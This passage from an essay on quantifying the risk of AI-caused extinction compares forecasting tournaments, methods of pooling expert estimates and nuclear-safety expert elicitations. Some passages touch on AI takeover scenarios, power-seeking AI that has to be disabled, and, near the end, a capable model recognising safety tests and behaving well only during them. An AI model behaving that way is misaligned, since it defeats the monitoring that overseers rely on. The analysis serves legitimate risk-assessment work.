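Arithmetic partly explains this disappointing result. If someone puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, she can't also give more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or higher, because those cases alone would raise her present estimate above 0.1%. People with very low estimates must therefore expect to change them very little. An event before 2030 that both sides now consider unlikely could still change their estimates a lot, so the 5% figure doesn't prove that events before then are irrelevant.

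People may also be poor at predicting how events will change their estimates. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes considering a scenario in which AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first, their median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 was 37%, well above their usual figure. When they spent about an hour on the question, it was 17%, below their usual figure. Many also said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet in the same two months several of them lowered their estimates because of political attention to AI.

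Forecasters may disagree even when they all accept the same fact. Participants also considered a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070. Ten said this would raise the risk of catastrophe and eight said it would lower it, and each group had members on both sides. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI is close.

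### A search for more informative questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by individually interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. They then named events that would change their estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already occurred. The answers formed a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

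The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their extinction estimates afterwards. Each question's score is the amount the forecaster expects to learn from its answer, as a share of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

| Subject of the question | Average score |
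|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% |
| AI systems take away many people's assets or basic freedoms by 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.7% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.4% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.3% |

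The second question has unusually concrete criteria. For example, AI systems would meet them by preventing at least 5% of a country's adult citizens from voting in a national election, or by freezing the assets of 1% of its population for more than a year.

Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, but the best question scored only 6.3%. Superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most informative. Experts also found these informative, but gave more weight than superforecasters did to whether anyone had successfully aligned advanced AI. There were only eight forecasters, so the exact ranking means little. The experts were also highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters relatively sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the groups favoured different questions because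 of their training or their opinions.

In both projects, sceptics expected actual harm to change their minds more than any theoretical result would, so an auditor who waits for the groups to agree may not see agreement until after a disaster.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The two sides in the 2023 project largely agreed that very capable AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant work.

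They also came close to agreeing on the chance that AI would eventually do great harm. The Institute asked about a group of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 on a ten-point scale. The groups' medians for at least one of these were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
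| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics expected most of the danger to come after 2100. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

Several beliefs explain how sceptics could expect very capable AI this century and still expect it to take over only centuries later. They thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group put that chance at 4%.

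But the near-agreement comes partly from the choice of outcomes. The groups remained very far apart on extinction by 2100. The concerned group's median for AI intentionally causing extinction was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, the ratio was only about 17. For a large fall in wellbeing through misuse of AI, the sceptics gave the higher figure, 4% against 2%. Including milder disasters brings the answers closer together even without a longer period. When the Institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, a much smaller ratio than for existential catastrophe.

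The thousand-year figures can't replace an extinction estimate in a comparison with a safety target. A limit of one in a million per year allows a 0.1% chance of extinction over 1,000 years, so the sceptics' 30% would meet it only if extinction made up no more than 1/300 of that figure. Their median for existential catastrophe before 2100 was already 0.12%. The sceptics' position therefore gives little support to a developer who wants to claim that AI is safe enough.

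### Two starting points

The fourth explanation is that the two groups disagreed about how to predict anything unusual. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and people respond to danger, and they thought extinction would require every event in a long chain to go badly. Concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived, and they thought survival would require a long chain of successes.

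An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 30% chance, its probability is about 0.24%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 95% chance, the probability of extinction is about 23%. None of the individual numbers looks unreasonable, yet the results differ almost a hundredfold and are of the same order as the two groups' medians. Changing one step from 30% to 40% would do little to close the gap. So it matters that the sceptics' summary of the other side left out the argument about survival.

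The groups also trusted different people. For the concerned group, the most informative event that could happen by 2030 would be at least three of five named alignment researchers halving their estimates of the risk. That would lower the group's median estimate to 6% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. For sceptics, the most informative event would be the median XPT superforecaster putting AI extinction at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants would treat their peers' changes of mind as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared, rather than simply follow the group. Even so, the typical sceptic didn't expect to be moved by evidence that reassured alignment researchers.

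Readers of the Institute's summary objected to calling this a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned group may accept long theoretical arguments only about AI, which would be special pleading rather than a general habit of thought. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so the long arguments could result from the position rather than cause it. The first reader answered that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

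Researchers could test the worldview explanation by asking the same people about unprecedented events in other fields. It would gain support if the concerned group also accepted long arguments about fusion power, for example. The Institute has suggested studying whether the difference appears in other debates. Until someone does, "worldview" is partly a label for the disagreement that the other three explanations don't account for.

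Karger concluded that the evidence favours the third and fourth explanations over the first two. That seems right, although the short-run explanation was put to a harder test than the others, because sceptics can't expect to change their minds much.

### Searching for confirmation

In their 2025 journal article on the XPT, Karger and colleagues suggest, less flatteringly, that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Four months of argument should have changed their forecasts more if they had weighed the evidence impartially. People may also seek confirmation more freely when they don't risk the embarrassment of soon being proved wrong.

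Karger and colleagues point out that participants who were strongly worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, when their forecasts would soon prove right or wrong. These participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

The first finding also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it is much more capable will give ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones, even if she weighs the evidence perfectly. The second finding is harder to explain innocently, though people often overestimate how many others share their views. The account applies equally well to sceptics, who also risk no embarrassment before 2100, so it is a reason to trust both groups less rather than to prefer the lower number.

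The 2023 project provides a little evidence against the idea that people only sought confirmation of their views. Six of the concerned participants changed their estimates, and all six became less worried, three of them in response to events in the news. If they had only been looking for confirmation, they would have found plenty to be alarmed about in the release of GPT-4.

### Selection and general pessimism

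Recruitment may explain much of the gap that existed before discussion began. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who worry about AI are more likely to join that movement and to choose AI risk as a career, and they then hear mostly from others who share the worry. This could also explain why discussion changed so little, since many of the experts had probably heard the sceptics' objections before.

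Of the 29 AI experts who took part, 27 put the probability of extinction by 2100 at roughly 0.1% or more. Any group of five or more of them would therefore have a median of at least about 0.1%, which is 13 times what the one-in-a-million limit allows. Removing everyone with ties to effective altruism, for example, could not bring the median down to the target if at least five people remained. It is harder to rule out bias from the absence of experts who never signed up, because nobody recorded their opinions.

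The experts may also be more pessimistic in general. Karger said that XPT participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, and suggested that some people see the world as more fragile, or governments as less competent, than others do. Rosenberg and colleagues write that the gap between experts and superforecasters was much more pronounced for AI than for other risks. That is true in percentage points, but the experts' probability of extinction from nuclear war was about seven times the superforecasters', almost the same ratio as for AI. Most of the ratio for AI could therefore come from something unrelated to AI.

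An auditor would be wrong to treat the experts' pessimism as a bias and subtract it. The two groups nearly agreed about natural disasters, which have a long record, so the experts don't inflate every estimate. If governments really are bad at responding to new dangers, that would raise the risk from both nuclear war and AI, so a well-informed person's estimates for the two should rise together.

### Unfamiliar arguments

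The less worried people may simply not know the case for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, who rated their familiarity with various concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI. One concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract says that 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

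People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI read about AI safety. About 9% of the sample worked in AI safety, and they would know the terms and be concerned whether or not one led to the other. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and he did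 not ask them for a probability of extinction.

Field also ran an experiment that addresses the cause more directly, randomly assigning each participant one of four short readings. Three were arguments for concern, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Agreement with the statements shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to establish that the readings had any effect. This was a weak test, since people rarely change their minds about a whole field after a few minutes of reading.

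The sceptics in the 2023 project spent much longer on the subject, a median of 80 hours. They could explain instrumental convergence and still put the risk at 0.12%. Unfamiliarity can't explain why superforecasters who know the arguments disagree with AI safety researchers, though it may explain why some machine-learning researchers are unconcerned, and the Harvard audience's answers suggest that newcomers change their minds more easily.

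### Combining divided opinions

Since nobody has found a fact that would settle the dispute, an auditor who needs one number has to combine the two groups' answers. The average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% is about 1.7%. Some forecasters prefer to convert the probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the odds. The odds here are 0.0038 and 0.0309, and their geometric mean is 0.0109, or a probability of about 1.1%.

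| Estimates combined | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| XPT: 0.38% and 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 2023 project: 0.12% and 20% | 10% | 1.7% |

The choice of averaging method barely matters for the XPT's medians, whose ordinary average is about 220 times the one-in-a-million limit and whose geometric mean is about 140 times. It matters much more when opinions are further apart, as in the 2023 project, where the ordinary average is about six times the geometric mean.

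A single very low estimate can also pull the geometric mean down sharply. Suppose a third group said one in five million. Pooling that equally with the AI experts' 3% would bring the geometric mean down to almost exactly the risk that the one-in-a-million limit allows by 2100. The ordinary average of the two could not fall below 1.5%, however low the third group's estimate. The ordinary average, which nuclear regulators also use, is therefore the better choice for a safety target.

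Both XPT medians exceed the one-in-a-million limit, so any weighted average of them does too. A forecaster who gives a low estimate may still consider the risk unacceptable. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Someone could think that the superforecasters' figure is also too high and that the true risk is practically zero. That person still has to decide how much weight to give the AI experts, whose 3% is equivalent to about 390 in a million per year. Even if everyone else says zero, the average yearly rate is below one in a million only if the experts' view gets a weight of less than about 1 in 390. For the limit of one in 100 million, the weight must be below 1 in 39,000. If the experts' answers are inflated, that is a reason to reduce the 3% itself, and the permitted weight rises in proportion. Without such a correction, a person who says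 that AI meets even the looser limit must be more than 99.7% confident that the experts are wrong.

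## Judging whether forecasts can support a very low number

Someone could justify near-certainty that the AI experts are wrong by showing that people with lower estimates are better forecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check. (It seems to count each deadline as a separate question.)

### The tournament's record so far

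According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on these questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

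| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But on climate technology, the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected faster change than superforecasters did, so the AI experts' advantage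 may come partly from a general tendency to expect one's own field to advance quickly.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. In a quiet period, people who predict that nothing dramatic will happen score well whether or not they understand the danger.

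The Institute also compared participants' accuracy with their long-run estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, so an auditor can't use past accuracy to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 and the experts' 3%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from a different survey. People who expected very capable AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

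More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What a quiet record can prove

Even a perfect score on the 38 questions would provide little evidence about a one-in-a-million claim. Suppose a forecaster gave each of the 38 events a one-in-a-million chance, when the real chance of each was one in 1,000. There would still be a 96% probability that none of them happened, in which case her forecasts would look perfect despite being too low by a factor of 1,000.

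Humanity's survival since the tournament is just as uninformative. The chance of surviving three years is 99.88% at the AI experts' rate of 3.9 in 10,000 per year, and 99.9997% at one in a million per year. A reader who initially considered the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 50.03%.

By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in n years, the 95% upper bound on its yearly rate is about 3/n. At a constant yearly rate r, the chance of n years without the event is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, or about 3. At any higher rate, the chance would be less than 5%.

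| Years without the event | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 70 (AI research since the 1950s) | 1 in 23 |
| 200,000 (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 67,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

The first row makes AI look safer than it should, because a chess program from 1970 could not have killed anyone, and years without a disaster from such programs are not evidence about future systems. Operators of reactors and aircraft can build up experience faster by running many at once. Four hundred reactors produce 10,000 reactor-years of evidence in 25 years. Evidence about human extinction cannot be built up this way because there is only one humanity.

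A very low probability can come from an argument instead of from observing many outcomes. For example, we can calculate from how a lottery draw works that someone who picks six numbers out of 49 has about a 1 in 14 million chance of matching all six.

### When the argument may be wrong

An argument for a low number can contain a mistake, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for one. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. An analyst who calculates a risk is really giving P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe *if* the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

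P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a developer argues carefully that the yearly risk of extinction from AI is one in a million, and an auditor sees a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw. If it does, she would fall back on the AI experts' rate. Her estimate is then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.00039 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000049

or 4.9 in a million. Four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Making the argument's own number smaller barely helps, because a result of one in a billion would still leave her at 3.9 in a million.

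The answer depends heavily on what she would believe if the argument failed:

| Yearly risk if the argument is flawed | Overall yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 4.9 in 100,000 (XPT superforecasters) | 1.5 in a million |
| 3.9 in 10,000 (XPT AI experts) | 4.9 in a million |
| 1 in 100 (the least that Hubinger's statement implies) | 101 in a million |

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing in which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most were slips in rounding or copying. The model or the underlying theory can also be wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test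 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

At least one very low estimate of extinction risk has rested on a flawed argument. Before an American particle collider started up, physicists calculated that the chance of it turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that if each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap. The argument relied on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. For the same reason, humanity's past survival is weaker evidence about the risk from AI.

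After correcting the gap, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't mean the danger is real. Ord and colleagues reply that when an argument gives an extremely low number, almost any alternative estimate will be higher, so doubt about the argument usually raises the overall risk estimate.

Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows P(X|not A), which is a weak point in their formula. They don't worry that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, because there is no plausible way it could and *not* dropping it seems equally likely to. A person who finds AI extinction almost as far-fetched could give P(X|not A) a tiny value and keep a tiny total. The formula doesn't refute that person, but they would have to defend the value they chose.

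A forecast, unlike a calculation, is supposed to include the forecaster's doubts about her own reasoning. The superforecasters' one-in-a-million median for extinction by 2030 suggests that many of them may have left them out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI will be capable of causing extinction by then, and a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2030 if it is. Those invented figures add 50 in a million to the risk, about six times what the looser limit allows for the period. A 5% chance of such a surprise seems modest for a group that assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that actually occurred.

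### Pipe breaks in American reactors

American regulators have nevertheless used expert panels to estimate rates far below one in a million. American reactors' emergency cooling systems have to cope with the largest cooling pipe suddenly breaking in two. Engineers regard that as extremely unlikely, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to know how unlikely before it relaxed the requirement.

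When analysts first tried to estimate such rates, in 1975, commercial reactors had fewer than 200 years of combined service. By the 3/n rule, a record of that length with no such events would have shown only that the rate was below 1.5% per year. The analysts therefore took their failure rates mainly from oil and gas pipelines, according to the NRC.

The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes a later attempt with twelve specialists from reactor makers, a plant operator, consultancies, laboratories, the Swedish regulator and a German safety organisation. A few panel members first calculated failure rates for some precisely described pipes and conditions, using operating records and models of how cracks grow. The staff then asked each panellist to compare other parts of the plant with those cases, rather than to estimate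 directly how often the biggest pipe would break. A panellist might say that a certain pipe was three times as likely to fail as the reference pipe, with a 5% chance that the true ratio was above 20 and a 5% chance that it was below a half.

The panellists also trained in giving numerical judgements, discussed common biases, and explained their numbers in day-long individual interviews. The staff combined the answers into yearly rates for breaks of six sizes. These are three of the results for pressurised-water reactors:

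| Size of opening | Leak, gallons per minute | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | More than 100 | 3.9 in 1,000 | 7.3 in 1,000 |
| 7 inches | More than 25,000 | 0.3 in a million | 1.6 in a million |
| 31 inches | More than 500,000 | 0.1 in 100 million | 2.9 in 100 million |

The NRC could check the panel's estimates only for the smallest breaks, because no larger ones had happened. Pressurized-water reactors had 3.6 small breaks per 1,000 reactor-years up to 2006, about half the panel's estimate. For boiling-water reactors, the other main American type, the estimate was within 20% of the observed rate. The estimate for the largest pipe is about 100,000 times lower than any observed rate, so it depends on engineers, who have seen many cracks and leaks, understanding how a crack becomes a leak and a leak becomes a break.

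The staff disclosed that individual estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. For the largest break in a pressurised-water reactor, the published range runs from 3.5 in 100 billion to 8.1 in 100 million. The staff also widened the ranges of panellists who were unusually confident, because experts tend to be overconfident.

The headline figures use the geometric mean of the panellists' estimates. The arithmetic mean gave significantly higher results, and the NRC declined to recommend one set of numbers for every purpose. The Commission's practice of comparing mean estimates with its safety goals therefore did not settle how to average different experts' opinions. When the staff chose a break size for a proposed rule on emergency cooling, they considered the results of all the methods rather than only the lowest.

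The estimates are also conditional. The panel left out earthquakes, valves stuck open and deliberate rule violations, and assumed that operators would keep running plants much as before. In the notation of Ord and colleagues, 2.9 in 100 million is P(X|A) for one route to one kind of accident. A broken pipe also doesn't necessarily lead to a melted core, since emergency cooling exists to prevent that.

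### Volcanoes at Yucca Mountain

In the 1990s the US Department of Energy was considering burying nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a region with several small extinct volcanoes. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) reports how ten earth scientists estimated the yearly chance that molten rock would enter the repository over the next 10,000 years.

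Geologists had been collecting data on the area for the project since 1979. Over about 18 months, the panel attended four workshops and two field trips, and heard from outside specialists who disagreed with one another. Coppersmith and Perman insist that expert judgement is a way of interpreting data, not a "substitute" for it.

The study's central calculation is simple. An expert divides the number of past volcanic events in a region by the length of time to get a rate, then multiplies by the share of the region's area that the repository occupies. That share is adjusted for the length of underground sheets of magma. To use invented round numbers, 20 events in 5 million years is a rate of four per million years. If the repository's effective area is 1/200 of the region, the chance of a hit is 2 in 100 million per year.

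The experts disagreed about which volcanoes to count, how far back to go and where to draw the region. Each assigned probabilities to the alternatives, which produced a distribution for each expert. Their means ranged from 0.16 to 3.3 in 100 million per year, about a twentyfold range. Coppersmith and Perman weighted the experts equally and got a mean of 1.5 in 100 million, with a 90% interval from 0.05 to 4.9 in 100 million. Only about a third of the variance came from differences between experts. The rest came from each expert's uncertainty about their own models, much of it because there were so few eruptions to count.

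Coppersmith and Perman also checked whether ten other scientists would have reached a different answer. They drew 1,000 simulated panels at random from the existing one, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and the mean hardly changed. This test would have missed any error that all ten shared. Applied to the XPT, it would measure how much the AI experts' median depends on the particular 29 who answered, but not how the forecasts of colleagues who would never have signed up might differ.

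The Department used the distribution as an input to its assessment of the whole repository's performance, and did not have to treat the number as final. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* re-examines the estimate after a 1999 magnetic survey looked for traces of buried volcanoes. William Hinze, a geophysicist who advised the NRC, told the Las Vegas Sun that most scientifically acceptable estimates lay between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million per year (*Panel reiterates chances slim of volcano affecting Yucca*, 2005). That whole range is below one in a million, though most of it is above the panel's mean.

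The geological record limits how far this estimate could be too low. Coppersmith and Perman note that the observed eruptions limited how high the experts' estimates could go. In the invented example, even if every eruption in the region hit the repository, the rate would be only four in a million per year. A 1% chance that the model is completely wrong therefore adds at most 4 in 100 million, which triples the estimate but leaves it far below one in a million. For AI extinction, no record limits the second term of the formula.

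### Weighting experts by test questions

Neither nuclear panel gave more weight to members who had proved more accurate. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk analysis, developed a method for weighting experts by accuracy. Experts answer the real questions along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each quantity, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

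If an expert's uncertainty is realistic, about 5% of the true answers should fall below her lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly realistic expert would match this pattern as badly as she did, or worse. The statistic behind it is

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of test questions, sᵢ the share of true answers in each of the four ranges and pᵢ the share expected there. The analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

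Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The first expert's four ranges contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers, and her score is about 0.68. The second gives ranges that are much too narrow, so the counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4, and his score is about 0.000005. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so experts can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. An expert below a chosen cut-off gets no weight, and the second expert's opinion would have almost no effect on the result.

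The XPT's 38 resolved questions could serve as rough test questions. But the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no relationship with estimates of long-run risk, so weighting people by their scores would probably barely change the combined extinction estimate. The approach also assumes that skill at the test questions carries over to the real one. A volcanologist who is good at dating lava flows is probably better than average at estimating eruption rates, but somebody who correctly predicted a language model's exam score may have no special insight into whether a far more capable system would kill people.

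### The supports that exist for AI

Some of the kinds of evidence that helped the nuclear panels also exist for AI, but mostly for harms much smaller than extinction. Cybercrime is the best documented of these harms. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They contrast it with the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. Researchers can also measure how far AI agents get in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

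Anterola and colleagues build on a six-step method published in 2025 by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. Like the pipe panel, they break a question that nobody can answer directly into parts that someone might be able to answer. An analyst describes a scenario, divides the attack into stages and estimates the chance that each stage succeeds if the earlier ones did. Multiplying these gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. With five stages at 50% each, that chance is about 3%. If AI raises each stage to 70%, it is about 17%. Where attackers have two ways in, the analyst instead calculates the chance that at least one works.

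The structure is sound, but most of the numbers are guesses. Anterola and colleagues want to replace them with estimates from expert panels, incident records and audits of safeguards.

A model like this could easily produce a very low extinction risk. If an AI system had to get past six independent barriers, with a 10% chance at each, its chance of success would be one in a million. However, an AI that can defeat one barrier might be able to defeat them all. If there is a 1% chance that the barriers either all hold or all fail, with the same 10% chance of failing, that possibility alone contributes 0.1%, a thousand times the model's result.

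| | Pipe breaks | Yucca Mountain | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant past events | Cracks, leaks and small breaks | Dated eruptions | None, though records exist of smaller harms |
| Link from the record to the rare event | Theory of how cracks grow | Eruption rate and area | No agreed model |
| What the experts estimated | Ratios to worked-out cases | The parts of a model | Usually the final probability |
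| Uncertainty recorded for each expert | Middle value and two bounds | A full distribution | Usually a single number |
| Check on the answer | Matches the rate of small breaks fairly well | Record limits how high the rate can be | None |

Without waiting for a disaster, a future panel could estimate parts of a scenario, give ranges and record what would make the model fail. Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a risk model on smaller, more common accidents. LEAP's forecasters have already estimated the chance that AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a model of extinction should also be able to predict events on that scale. A correct prediction would support the model's account of small disasters but wouldn't show how often they grow into large ones.

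A developer could also offer more than one argument. When physicists assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider might produce a dangerous black hole, they argued that such a black hole would evaporate and that, even if it didn't, it would be unable to shed its electric charge. They then showed that, if both claims were wrong, either the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the AI experts' rate applies in that case, the possibility adds about 0.04 in a million per year to the risk, which is well within the looser limit but about four times the stricter one.

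Safety arguments for AI are hard to make independent of each other. One argument might be that a model lacks the ability to cause extinction, and another that the company's monitoring would catch it trying. But both could rely on tests that a capable model could recognise and behave well in. If there is a 1% chance that the tests are misleading, the second argument hardly reduces that doubt.
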